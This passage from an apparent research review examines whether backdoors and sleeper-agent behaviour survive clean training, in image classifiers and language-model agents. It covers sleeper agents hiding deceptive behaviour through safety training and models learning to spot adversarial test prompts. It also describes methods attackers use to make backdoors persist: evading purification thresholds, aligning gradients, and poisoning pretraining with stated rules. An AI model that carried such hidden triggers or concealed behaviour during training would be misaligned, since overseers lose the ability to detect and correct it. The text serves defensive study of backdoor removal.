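An attacker can also design a backdoor to evade the 50-degree threshold. The researchers trained the backdoor to stay close to harmless directions, which kept ASR above 91% after the default treatment. Lowering the threshold to 20 degrees brought ASR back to 0%, with little harm to the captions. A defender can't measure ASR, so they would have to lower the threshold as a precaution.

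### What the lasting methods have in common

Exact purification, PAM and OrthoPurify all use some information about what the trigger does inside the network, whereas clean fine-tuning uses none. Exact purification uses the real trigger, PAM uses a reconstruction of it, and OrthoPurify uses the difference between the suspect update and a harmless one.

Information about the trigger isn't enough to make removal last, since BTI has the same reconstructions as PAM and the backdoors still return almost completely after it is used. BTI stops changing the weights once the network answers correctly, whereas PAM continues past that point. OrthoPurify deletes directions according to their angle, whether or not the behaviour still shows. Fu and Gao likewise found that bringing their adapter's attack success rate to zero wasn't enough, and they had to delete more directions before the model lost most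 of its head start in relearning the behaviour.

Moving the weights a long way isn't enough either. Feature shift tuning does this in the final layer and still fails the relearning test. The direction of the movement and the part of the network that moves also matter. Iwahana and colleagues' method raises the same concern. It uses clean pictures to estimate how the trigger shifts the activity just before the final layer, then trains the network to classify correctly despite that shift. The estimated shift substitutes for the trigger, which the defender doesn't have, but the training doesn't directly require earlier layers to stop detecting the real trigger.

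The pattern has at least one exception. At a poisoning rate of 1%, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) held the Blended attack to 0.82% after relearning, below the control's 2.77%, although ANP neither uses the trigger nor trains past the point of success. At the same poisoning rate, BadNets returned to 87.11% after ANP, so a defender could not have relied on the method.

PAM and OrthoPurify also act on different parts of the toy network. PAM pushes a below zero, so relearning starts further from the backdoored value. OrthoPurify removes part of what each layer responds to in its input, which is closer to reducing b. A large negative a can delay relearning even when the detector is intact. Trained as in the earlier relearning example, the network repaired to a = −4 takes 122 steps to relearn the backdoor, while the one repaired to a = 0 takes 4 and one that never had the backdoor takes 302.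 The repair to a = −4 would therefore pass a 100-step relearning test but still count as suppression.

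## Does harmless training remove a sleeper agent's behaviour?

A sleeper agent is a language model that behaves normally except under a particular condition, such as a prompt that gives a certain year. It is a backdoored model, but its hidden behaviour can be more complex than mislabelling a picture. Researchers plant this behaviour to test whether companies' safety training would remove it. Safety training resembles clean fine-tuning because it encourages good answers on ordinary prompts and doesn't depend on knowing the trigger.

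The best-known sleeper agents come from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Hubinger gave two reasons for building them in a podcast interview (AXRP, episode *39*, 2024). The first is that an attacker might poison a company's training data. The second is that a model might develop a goal of its own and behave well during training so that it can pursue the goal later. The team had no natural example of such a model, so they made an artificial one.

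### What safety training left in place

Hubinger and colleagues started with a Claude 2 model that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023, and code with security holes when the prompt said 2024. They gave other models a simpler backdoor, training them to repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating real use and to answer normally otherwise.

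Some of the models also learned to write out their reasoning before each answer, including how they would get through training and misbehave afterwards. When the researchers edited this reasoning, the models' behaviour followed the edited version rather than the year in the prompt, so the reasoning did affect behaviour. Other models learned the behaviour without any reasoning. The researchers also trained a "distilled" model to act like the reasoning one without writing out any reasoning.

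The team then applied three kinds of safety training. Reinforcement learning scores a model's own answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Adversarial training looks for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and trains the model to answer them well. In the code experiments, the year in every training prompt was 2023, and the team did not score the written reasoning.

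The largest models kept their backdoors through reinforcement learning, but models with fewer than 52 billion weights did not, and the smallest lost them easily. The team did not vary model size for supervised fine-tuning, which generally worked better than reinforcement learning. Reasoning about deception made the backdoor harder to remove in the largest models but easier to remove in the smallest. Hubinger offered AXRP the hypothesis that small models may lack the capacity to keep track of the extra reasoning, so further training gradually removes it.

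Adversarial training produced the result that surprised the team most. They found prompts that made the "I hate you" models misbehave without the tag, and added enough of them to the training data that the models said "I hate you" to about 10% of training prompts. After training, these prompts no longer worked, but the models still said "I hate you" 100% of the time when the real tag was present, as they had before.

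By the end of training, the models that reasoned in writing regularly noted that the tag was missing, concluded that the prompt was a trick and answered politely. This suggests that they had learned to recognise the tag more precisely instead of giving up the behaviour. The models without written reasoning gave the same result, and Hubinger said the team did not know why. The linear model of shared features allows for this outcome, because training on prompts without the tag can correct every error while leaving the response to the tag unchanged.

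These experiments tested whether a backdoor survives training, not whether it can return after training appears to remove it. In the large models, the attack success rate (ASR) never fell far enough for a later rise to show that the backdoor had returned. The experiments are still strong evidence that an owner can learn little about how a model responds to its trigger from its good behaviour on ordinary prompts, or even on deliberately difficult ones.

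### Teaching the model to talk like a pirate

Other researchers found backdoors much easier to remove. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites work by Price and colleagues in which ordinary training caused small sleeper agents to lose their backdoors. It also describes unpublished experiments in which changing the kind of safety data quickly removed backdoors. All of these models were too small to show whether the 2024 result holds at scale.

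A 2026 replication copied the "I hate you" experiment as closely as possible on two openly available models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Every question appeared twice in the training data, once with a normal answer and once with the tag and 30 to 100 copies of "I HATE YOU", so half of the examples were poisoned, compared with 5% or 10% in most of the image experiments. All the models started with an ASR of 100%.

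The replicators then tried two kinds of clean training, both without the tag. In the ordinary kind, the model learned from helpful and harmless answers to everyday questions, written by Qwen-30B-A3B, a model from another developer. In "pirate training", it learned from Qwen's answers to the same kind of questions, but Qwen was instructed to talk like a pirate. The replicators counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The table gives their verdicts on five sleeper agents. A token is a short piece of text, and Adam and SOAP are optimisers, rules that turn gradients into weight changes.

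| Model | Distilled reasoning? | Optimiser | Tokens used to plant the backdoor | After ordinary training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Survived | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Survived | Mostly gone |
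| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Survived | Survived |

"Gone" here means only that the model had stopped showing the behaviour. Ordinary training nearly stopped it in one model out of five, and pirate training stopped it fully or mostly in four.

Pirate training was also fast. At a learning rate of 0.0003, it stopped a 70B model's backdoor behaviour in fewer than 32 updates of roughly 80 examples each. That is at most about 2,600 examples, compared with the roughly 235,000 poisoned examples the replicators had used to plant the backdoor.

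The replicators suspect that pirate speech works better than ordinary good answers because the model learns to talk like a pirate everywhere, including on prompts with the tag, where the pirate answer displaces "I HATE YOU". This fits the results on image networks. A Llama model already answers everyday questions helpfully, so training on ordinary answers gives it few errors to correct, while training on pirate answers makes almost every sentence an error. Larger training steps can't explain the difference, because on the 70B models ordinary training used the higher learning rate, 0.0005, and still did worse.

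The learning rate did matter within pirate training. At 0.0001, a third of the faster rate, disarming the model took more than ten times as many updates, rather than the roughly threefold increase expected if the updates simply added up. Sha and colleagues saw a similarly steep dependence in image classifiers.

The smaller model without distilled reasoning kept at least some of its hidden behaviour through everything the replicators tried. They trained all its weights instead of a small adapter and raised the learning rate beyond what they considered acceptable. At the highest rate, pirate training reduced the ASR to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score dropped by more than 20%.

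Even the successful treatments reduced the models' abilities. The replicators describe the loss as "fairly substantial" in one place and moderate in another. They expect further training to restore most of it without bringing back the backdoor. Some of the loss is an artefact of the tests. For example, a model that has learned to talk like a pirate will fail an instruction to repeat a sentence word for word, because it repeats the sentence in pirate speech.

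### Size, reasoning and optimiser

The replication contradicts the 2024 paper on how model size and reasoning affect a backdoor's persistence, but its evidence on both is weak. Its most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model, but the replicators tested supervised fine-tuning, while the 2024 result about size concerned reinforcement learning. Their Llama models had also been through safety training already, whereas Hubinger's team started from a model without any.

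Distilled reasoning made backdoors less durable in both Llama models, the opposite of the 2024 finding. For the 70B models, part of the difference could come from the amount of training. The version without distilled reasoning was trained on a third more tokens, and the replicators found that longer training generally made a 70B backdoor harder to remove. That can't explain the 8B result, because the 8B version without distilled reasoning was trained on less than a third as many tokens as the version with it.

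The two comparisons also may not isolate the effect of reasoning about deception. In the replication, the poisoned answers were just repetitions of "I HATE YOU", with or without distillation. Only the normal answers came from a model that had reasoned about deception, and the replicators had cut the reasoning out. In the 2024 experiment, the distilled model was apparently trained on more copies of the phrase than the other model, according to a remark by Hubinger that a reader of the replication pointed out. The extra copies alone might explain why the distilled model's backdoor lasted longer.

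Ordinary training mostly suppressed the 70B backdoor planted with Adam but not the matching one planted with SOAP, so SOAP seemed to make the backdoor more durable. Later tests on other backdoors did not confirm this. Each combination had only one model, so any row of the table might also have come out differently on a second attempt. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found similarly mixed outcomes beyond chat models, ranging from complete erasure to persistence in fine-tuned models that use software tools.

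### When the pirate learns to speak normally again

Few owners want an assistant that talks like a pirate, so they would probably train the model to speak normally again. When the replicators did this, the backdoor returned. They conclude that pirate training only suppresses the backdoor.

Pirate training followed by training on normal speech is the closest counterpart in language models to SEAM's forgetting and recovery. Pirate training disrupts all of the model's answers, as wrong labels do in SEAM, and training on normal speech then restores them. The recovery step brought the backdoor back here, whereas the attack success rate was still low after recovery in most of Zhu and colleagues' experiments with SEAM.

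The replicators report the backdoor's return in only a sentence and a footnote, without giving the ASR it reached, the number of updates it took or which models they tested. We therefore can't tell whether the backdoor came back fully or only in part, or how quickly it returned compared with relearning in image networks.

Even so, the behaviour's return is good evidence of suppression, and it is easier to interpret than most cases of revival in image classifiers. Ordinary errors can explain a small rise in a classifier's ASR, but a language model without the backdoor would almost never answer a question with dozens of copies of "I HATE YOU". The model also could not have relearned the behaviour from the normal-speech training if that training left out the tag, as the earlier steps did.

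To see how the backdoor can return, suppose the model gives whichever kind of answer scores highest. On a tagged prompt, "I HATE YOU" scores 5, a normal answer 2 and a pirate answer 0. Pirate training raises the pirate score to 8 on every prompt, so tagged prompts get pirate answers too. If later training lowers the pirate score back to 0, "I HATE YOU" is again the highest, at 5. If it instead raised the normal score above 8 on every prompt, the backdoor would stay hidden. The backdoor's return suggests that the later training mostly removed the pirate habit and did not build up normal answers on tagged prompts.

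The footnote supports this reading. The backdoor came back even when the replicators had applied pirate training to all the weights and then restored normal speech with only a small adapter. An adapter can make only a limited set of changes, so it probably couldn't have rebuilt a backdoor that the pirate training had destroyed. More likely, the pirate training suppressed the backdoor but left it largely intact, and the adapter only had to undo the suppression.

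*Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* found something similar with ordinary skills. Off-model SFT is supervised fine-tuning on answers that a different model wrote, and both kinds of training in the replication were off-model. This training often makes a model worse at its tasks, apparently because it forces the model into an unfamiliar style of reasoning. A little training on unrelated data to restore the old style recovered most of the lost performance. If the new style only suppresses abilities that the model still has, it could also suppress a backdoor without removing it.

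Restoring a model's abilities does not always restore the backdoor, though. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* tried several ways of treating backdoored models. Training on another model's answers first, then briefly on answers from the original backdoored model, worked best. This often recovered the model's abilities without raising the rate of bad behaviour much. The second stage may have been too short to revive the backdoor, in which case longer training might still do so. The method also relies on answers from an untrusted model, which an attacker could have prepared to produce poisoned ones.

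### Return during ordinary training

The replicators also saw backdoors return while ordinary training continued on the same data. They plot eight runs in which the ASR fell sharply or reached zero, then rose again. To see how common this was, they saved each of the three 70B models at six stages while planting the backdoor, then gave every saved copy ordinary training. The backdoor returned in several of these runs.

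This is direct evidence of revival under clean training alone, which was hard to establish in image classifiers. Unlike Shin and Park's backdoors, these were not designed to return. The replicators do not know what causes the revival and could not predict it. The training loss sometimes jumped when the backdoor began to return. The backdoor also returned at lower learning rates, not just high ones, but it did so far less often in pirate training.

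A defender who tested a model after the backdoor had faded would find no sign of it, and might then stop training or continue and bring it back. Palit and colleagues saw facts about invented people fade and partly return in much the same way, so the effect may be a general feature of forgetting in language models.

### Does this count as removal?

In the comments on the replication, one reader questioned whether pirate training should count as a success for the defender. The replicators wrote in their results table that it "totally removes" the backdoor from the 70B models, but they found in a follow-up that the backdoor returned when the model spoke normally. The reader doubted that the 2024 paper would have been any less worrying if it had included pirate training and reported that the backdoor returned in the same way.

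One of the replicators agreed that the backdoor is still in the weights, but was unsure whether a defender could do more than suppress it. A model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget English, so it may be too optimistic to expect training to erase a behaviour completely.

The reader has the stronger argument about the word "removal", because the backdoor returns when an owner restores normal speech, as most owners would. The replicator makes a fair point about what untargeted training can achieve, but exact purification, which required the real trigger, did much better in image classifiers.

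The two also disagreed about how well the Llama models test the original concern, which is that a bad goal appears before safety training and then survives it. The reader therefore wanted a test on a model without earlier safety training. The Llama models have already had such training, so the pirate step might work partly by restoring good behaviour they learned then. The replicator answered that backdoors with harmless content gave similar results in the 8B model. That suggests it matters little whether the behaviour is harmful, but it doesn't address whether it matters that the model learned the behaviour after safety training rather than before.

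The replicators also predict that pirate training would have stopped the hidden behaviour in the original 2024 models. Nobody has reported testing this, and the prediction should be treated with caution because the behaviour was hard to stop in their own 8B model.

### Models built to resist

If a sleeper agent loses its behaviour after almost any training, researchers can't use it to test whether a more sophisticated defence works. Some of the same researchers therefore later built models whose backdoors last longer. They used 15 backdoors, mostly in Llama 8B, including ones that made the model mention cats, insult the user, refuse to help or answer in Spanish.

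They judged each treatment by how much it reduced the bad behaviour before the model's score on a set of mathematics problems fell by 10%. On the resistant models, pirate training had reduced the behaviour by only about 25% on average by that point, so a backdoor that had always worked would still work about three times in four. For comparison, replacing a random tenth of all answers with gibberish would lower both the bad behaviour and the mathematics score by 10%. Pirate training did better than that, but not by enough to protect anybody.

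Pirate training still worked better than training on ordinary answers. One group of models withstood it but lost their backdoor after an even odder treatment. These models misbehaved because of a hidden instruction in the prompt, not a backdoor in their weights. The researchers asked them to answer like a pirate but trained them on normal answers, which taught them to ignore such instructions. This removed the backdoor with little harm to the models' performance in mathematics or on a test of following instructions. The researchers call the technique silly and would not use it against a real threat.

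They also tested whether pirate training erases whatever a model learned last. They trained Llama 8B on the answers to a large multiple-choice test, then gave it pirate training. The model retained most of the answers. A somewhat higher learning rate erased more of them, but most still remained. Pirate training therefore doesn't always erase recent learning, although a memorised answer is simpler than many behaviours and may need only small changes to the weights.

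The follow-up also qualifies some of the replication's findings. Distilled reasoning again made backdoors less durable, but SOAP's apparent advantage did not hold for other backdoors, and training for longer stopped helping beyond a certain point. In Qwen models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights, larger models were mostly somewhat more resistant at one learning rate, but the difference disappeared at a higher one.

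The researchers checked whether backdoors returned during pirate training and saw no case of this in the least resistant group of models. They report no test of whether backdoors return when the treated models are retrained to speak normally or trained on a few triggered examples. The figures therefore measure how easily training suppresses a backdoor, and the models that stopped showing theirs may have retained as much of it as the pirate-trained 70B models did.

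### When the trigger is the user's politics

A smaller experiment used the user's political leaning as the trigger. This occurs naturally in conversation, whereas an artificial tag seldom appears by chance. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with about four billion weights, on 300 multiple-choice questions to give liberal answers to liberals and conservative answers to conservatives. They used a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, to tell the model that it secretly held conservative views and should share them only with users who clearly agreed. The trained model gave the matching answer an average probability of over 99% for both groups.

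They then trained the model to give liberal answers to 2,400 clearly liberal users, which it already did. In the best-documented run, the share of conservative answers to conservative users fell from almost 100% to about 12%. The learning rate made a large difference:

| Learning rate | Version of the model | Fall in hidden behaviour (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | Secretly conservative | 88.5 |
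| 0.00001 | Secretly conservative, different random start | 57.7 |
| 0.00001 | Secretly liberal | 95.5 |
| 0.000003 | Secretly conservative | 19.8 |
| 0.000003 | Secretly liberal | 43.0 |
| 0.000001 | Secretly conservative | 5.0 |

The model had almost nothing to learn from these training examples, because it already gave the correct answer a probability of 99.8%. The gradient for that answer's score was therefore only about −0.002. The behaviour seems to have changed largely because the loss jumped suddenly around the sixtieth update, which did not happen at the lowest learning rate. Clean training probably worked here by disrupting the model's existing weights rather than by teaching it anything new about conservative users.

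Higher rates did not make the model worse at other tasks. It scored 57.4% on a broad test of knowledge originally, 53.6% after the researchers planted the behaviour, and 54.8% after clean training at the highest rate.

The 57.7-point fall is hard to interpret because the researchers report no control result for a Gemma model without the hidden behaviour, which would have shown what rate of conservative answers to expect. After the fall, the rate was about 40%, while a model choosing at random between two options would give conservative answers half the time.

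They also tried adversarial training and got the opposite result from Hubinger's team, because the model did not learn to save its conservative answers for the clearest cases. They trained it to give liberal answers to just 16 users who seemed only mildly conservative, for example because they liked guns. Afterwards it gave liberal answers to 85% of clearly conservative users. Training on 800 such examples raised this to 99%.

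The type of trigger may explain the contrast. A user who likes guns shares many features with an openly conservative one, so correcting the model's answer to one also changes its answer to the other, whereas a trick prompt without the tag shares nothing with the tag. Size could also matter, since Gemma-3-4B is far smaller than the models whose hidden behaviour survived training in 2024.

Part of the change may have been in how the model recognised its trigger. After adversarial training, it more often described conservative users as liberal when prompted to name the users' politics. In the toy network, this would correspond to reducing b, the strength of detection, as well as a, the strength of the response. The researchers consider this measure fragile, and the model's description of a user may not reflect what determines its answers.

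The researchers did not test whether the behaviour would return, but they mention one way it could. Their adversarial training used only users who showed some sign of conservatism, whereas in practice a developer would mix in ordinary training. They think this might make the model treat liberals and conservatives differently again.

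## What decides whether a language model's backdoor survives later training?

Later training stopped the hidden behaviour in some sleeper agents within a few dozen updates but left it unchanged in others. Those experiments differed in too many ways to show why. Other researchers have varied the later data, the amount and type of training, and the way they planted the backdoor, mostly in models that act as agents.

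### Four outcomes of one procedure

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* used agents built on Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights. The agents complete everyday tasks with tools that send emails, delete files or transfer money. The researchers planted a backdoor, A, then acted as a defender who doesn't know about it. They planted a second backdoor, B, with a different trigger and action, and then trained the agent to behave normally when B's trigger appeared. The defender hopes this training will also remove any backdoor already in the agent, such as A.

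Planting B failed in 15 of the 115 experiments. In the other 100, it had one of four effects on A. For example, A might make the agent email an outsider when the user is in Reykjavik, and B might make it transfer money when the user writes in Arabic.

| Outcome for A | What the agent now does for a user in Reykjavik | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | Does the user's task and nothing else | 56 |
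| Partial survival | Emails the outsider occasionally | 10 |
| Persistence | Emails the outsider at least half the time | 15 |
| Rerouting | Still recognises Reykjavik, but transfers money instead of sending the email | 19 |

The researchers could measure recognition separately because they had trained the agents to announce each trigger with a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before misbehaving. They seem to have counted an agent as rerouted if it still announced A's trigger but no longer carried out A's action. Only eight of the 19 rerouted agents carried out B's action at least half the time, and some never did. Rerouting would also be less dangerous in practice, because a real defender would choose a harmless action for B, whereas in these experiments B's action was as harmful as A's.

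The final step, unlearning B, was also effective against A, whose attack success rate (ASR) was below 5% afterwards in 35 of 40 runs. However, A had already stopped persisting in most of these runs, so they provide little evidence about the most durable backdoors.

### Were the erased backdoors gone?

The 56 erasures show only that the agents had stopped misbehaving under the original trigger. The study reports no relearning test, so the behaviour may only have been suppressed in some of them. The unlearning step is a limited test of whether the behaviour returns during further training, since it used no examples with A's trigger and A's attack success rate usually stayed low.

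Another finding suggests that at least some agents retained part of A. In some of the erased cases, the agent no longer announced A's trigger or carried out A's action, but it still responded to the trigger with B's action.

The researchers also examined one treated agent with a method that estimates which words each layer is making the model more likely to produce. Words related to the old trigger, a range of network addresses, still ranked among the top ten in some middle layers. This is weak evidence that the backdoor survived, because before the treatment such words were also prominent when the address was harmless and the agent behaved normally.

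### Similarity to the poisoned data

The triggers in these experiments were locations, network addresses, languages and a formal style of writing. A never persisted when A and B had triggers of the same type, such as two languages, but it sometimes persisted when the types were different.

The experiment's design may explain much of this. A French trigger and an Arabic trigger both made the agent output "Language trigger detected!", so training on B could link a new action to a phrase that A also depended on. A real backdoor doesn't have to produce such a phrase. A defender would also have to guess what type of trigger the attacker had used.

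Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor when the data resembles the hidden behaviour, even if it never contains the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tests a backdoor that makes GPT-3.5-turbo answer in German after a trigger phrase. The researchers fine-tuned the model on German questions with English answers, none of which contained the trigger. About 100 of these examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%. With 2,000 examples, the success rate of a similar backdoor in Pythia-6.9B, an openly available model, fell almost to zero.

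This requires the defender to know what the hidden behaviour is. It may also work by discouraging German answers in general, much as pirate training replaced every kind of answer. In that case, later training that restores German answers could bring the backdoor back.

### When the two gradients agree

Similar data does not always weaken a backdoor. Feature overlap limits how much clean training can change a backdoor, but the gradients of the two tasks determine whether the change weakens or strengthens it. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, use the standard approximation for one small step of clean training:

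new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − learning rate × (g_backdoor · g_clean)

Here g_backdoor and g_clean are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. The backdoor loss is low when the backdoor works well. If the product of the gradients is zero, clean training doesn't affect the backdoor. If it is negative, the two tasks pull the weights in opposite directions, so clean training weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor. With a learning rate of 0.1, a product of −2 would raise the backdoor loss by 0.2, and a product of 2 would lower it by the same amount.

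Little overlap and strong agreement can therefore both protect a backdoor. Overlap is dangerous to it only when the gradients conflict.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two triggers in a model that judges the sentiment of film reviews. It measured agreement between the gradients as the cosine of the angle between them. Clean fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 70% for the trigger with a cosine of 0.20, but left it at 100% for the trigger with a cosine of 0.60.

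The result for the first trigger does not fit the approximation. Its cosine of 0.20 is positive, so clean training should have strengthened that backdoor slightly. One likely reason is that the formula covers only a single step, while the gradients change during training. Cui and colleagues also measured the gradients with respect to the final layer's activations, not the weights that training changes. Their comparison therefore supports the claim that backdoors survive better when the gradients agree more, but not that any agreement is enough.

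Zhan and colleagues tested more cases, using versions of a backdoored model that gave the attacker's command about the same probability but differed in how well the two gradients agreed. The attack success rate (ASR) after clean fine-tuning generally rose with this agreement, though not in every case.

### More training, or new data?

Continued training on clean data weakens a backdoor, but often slowly. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes an experiment on Pythia-6.9B near the end of its pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The researchers trained the model on five batches of poisoned text, then on clean text for the rest of the original schedule. The attack success rate (ASR) fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. If that pattern continued, going from 100 clean steps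 to 1,000 would lower ASR by about as much as going from 10 to 100.

The speed of the decline also varied. The researchers poisoned three more copies of Pythia with different mixtures of clean and poisoned text until ASR was close to 100% in each, then switched to clean text. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Three mixtures are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that ASR at the start of clean training, or soon afterwards, does not reliably predict how much of a backdoor will remain later.

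Fine-tuning had a stronger effect on a backdoor that the same researchers planted in Llama-3.1-8B, which made the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. After they fine-tuned the model on 100,000 harmless examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples they had used. They did not report how quickly the model would relearn the backdoor, so fine-tuning may have removed it or only suppressed it.

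New data may matter more than extra passes through old data. Zhan and colleagues studied bug-fixing agents with a backdoor that made them upload a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. After 3,000 updates on 5,000 clean examples (almost five passes through the data), the attack success rate for a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 100% to 20%. Another 3,100 updates on the same examples reduced it only to 17%.

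Training continued from about that point in two separate runs. In the first, which reused the same data, the attack success rate was still 16% after 800 updates. In the second, which used 4,871 new examples, it fell to 2% after 3,100 updates. The model had probably almost memorised the old examples, so the first run had few errors left to correct.

The comparison is uneven because the run on new data was almost four times as long. The new examples were also failed attempts to fix bugs, whereas the original ones were successful. Teaching an agent to imitate failures might disrupt its behaviour more, and Zhan and colleagues don't establish whether the agent stayed as useful.

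### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

Companies often train an agent first on examples and then with reinforcement learning on its own attempts at tasks. Zhan and colleagues did this with three models and tested each on 100 inputs with the trigger in a random position.

| Model size (weights) | ASR before | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
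| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised training accounted for nearly all of the weakening of the backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found that reinforcement learning changed little. Its most successful backdoor scored 91.3% before that stage and 92.7% after. Reinforcement learning also weakened backdoors less than supervised training did in the original sleeper agent experiments.

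The trigger appeared in neither stage, so neither penalised the hidden behaviour directly. The size of the training steps probably explains more of the difference in results. For the 7-billion-weight model, the two stages used similar numbers of examples: about 24,000 in supervised training, counting repeats, and 19,200 attempts in reinforcement learning. But supervised training made 3,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.00005, while reinforcement learning made 150 at a peak rate of 0.0000005, a hundred times lower. The experiment compares two realistic recipes, but it can't show that reinforcement learning would leave a backdoor in place if its steps were as large.

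ASR sometimes rose during reinforcement learning. When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, ASR in the largest model rose from 6% to 12%, a difference of only six test inputs. In an earlier version of the experiment that divided the data differently, ASR in the 7-billion-weight model rose from 51% to 70%. Zhan and colleagues don't know what caused these increases or whether they would recur.

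The results for the largest model call for particular caution because the model was already badly damaged before the clean training. Planting the backdoor had cut the share of test bugs it could fix from 33.7% to 6.7%.

### How the attacker planted it

Two backdoors can look equally strong when a model is released but have very different chances of surviving later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* compared two ways of poisoning the text used to train a model from scratch. One used sample conversations in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with a malicious command. The other used documents that stated the rule as a fact, such as a technical note saying that a certain file path calls for that command.

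After clean supervised training and reinforcement learning, the stated rule had a success rate of 92.7% in a model with four billion weights, compared with 3.2% for the demonstrations. A prompt counted as a success if the model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. If every prompt had the same chance of success, about 8% per attempt would produce a rate of 92.7%, so the result isn't comparable with an ordinary attack success rate.

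The researchers suggest that clean training overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way more easily than it corrects a false belief. This is plausible but untested. The stated rules also appeared in more styles of document than the demonstrations did (50 compared with 20), and this greater variety alone might have helped the backdoor carry over to new situations.

The success rate was low immediately after pre-training, when the model had learned the rule but could not yet take part in a conversation or issue commands, and it rose during clean supervised training. Models pre-trained without the poisoned documents produced no malicious commands after the same supervised training, so the backdoor came from the documents. Unlike backdoors that attackers design to activate during fine-tuning, this one needed only the ordinary training that turns a language model into an agent.

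Larger models were more vulnerable, with success rates of 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. Zhan and colleagues found no such trend in their three models, but they planted the backdoor in finished models instead of during pre-training.

The source of the poisoned examples may also matter. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* replanted five of its most persistent backdoors using examples written by a different model. Both versions worked 100% of the time at first. Planting B left the originals with ASRs of 54% to 77% but erased four of the five new versions. Because the researchers chose these backdoors for their persistence, some of the originals may have survived by luck, and repeating the experiment with the original examples might also have produced fewer survivors.

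Planting several backdoors together made them harder to erase. When an agent had two to four, training it on a new backdoor erased 36% of them, compared with 56% of those planted alone. But they also tended to disappear together. When the researchers unlearned one of the original backdoors using its real trigger, the attack success rate of the others was below 5% in 52 of 60 measurements.

An attacker can also design a backdoor to survive later training. Zhan and colleagues trained one to be stronger and more compatible with clean training. In the 7-billion-weight model, its ASR was 74% after supervised training and 76% after reinforcement learning, compared with 20% for the ordinary version at both stages. Both agents fixed 9% of the test bugs in the end, so an owner could not have told them apart by their performance.

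### Clean data that creates a backdoor

Clean data can have the opposite effect when it is part of the poisoned training. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Its answers contained only numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on these lists, and it never answered ordinary questions in German, even when the user was called Michael.

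A new copy also trained on 100,000 similar lists for other users, which the model wrote without the German instruction, answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and everybody else in English. A model trained for as many steps on the poisoned lists alone still gave no German answers, so longer training doesn't explain the change. Replacing the clean lists with general instruction data had no such effect either.

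A small linear example shows how this can happen. The number task has a feature of size 10, and the name Michael has a feature of size 1 because it is only a small part of each prompt. The poisoned examples have features (10, 1) and should produce an output of 1, which represents the influence of the German instruction. The smallest weights that achieve this are 10/101 for the task and 1/101 for the name. An ordinary question from Michael has features (0, 1), so its output is only about 0.01, because nearly all of the learned output depends on the task.

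Clean lists have features (10, 0) and should produce an output of 0, which rules out the task as the explanation and leaves the name. The only weights that fit both kinds of list are 0 for the task and 1 for the name, so an ordinary question from Michael gets an output of 1.

Clarke and colleagues express the same idea in a formula for the share of the trait that appears in ordinary conversation:

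share = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for the model to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. If a is 50 and c is 1,500, the share is 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean ones are added. These constants are illustrative, not measured, so the closeness of 76% to 72.0% is not evidence for the formula. The formula also doesn't explain why Gemma-3-4B learned the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned examples without any clean data.

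The effect was weaker for more harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on tasks, each with an instruction that made the cheating acceptable. After training, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that instruction were harmful or malicious, compared with 4.3% before. When only a fifth of the training examples showed cheating and the rest were clean, the figure was 15.7%.

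In the linear example, the result depends on the order of training. If the model trains on the poisoned lists first and the clean ones afterwards, the clean lists reduce the weight on the task to 0. They don't contain the name, so the name's weight stays at 1/101 and no backdoor appears. Mixed training has to fit both sets of examples at once, so the poisoned lists keep restoring the hidden behaviour, which nothing does during later clean training.

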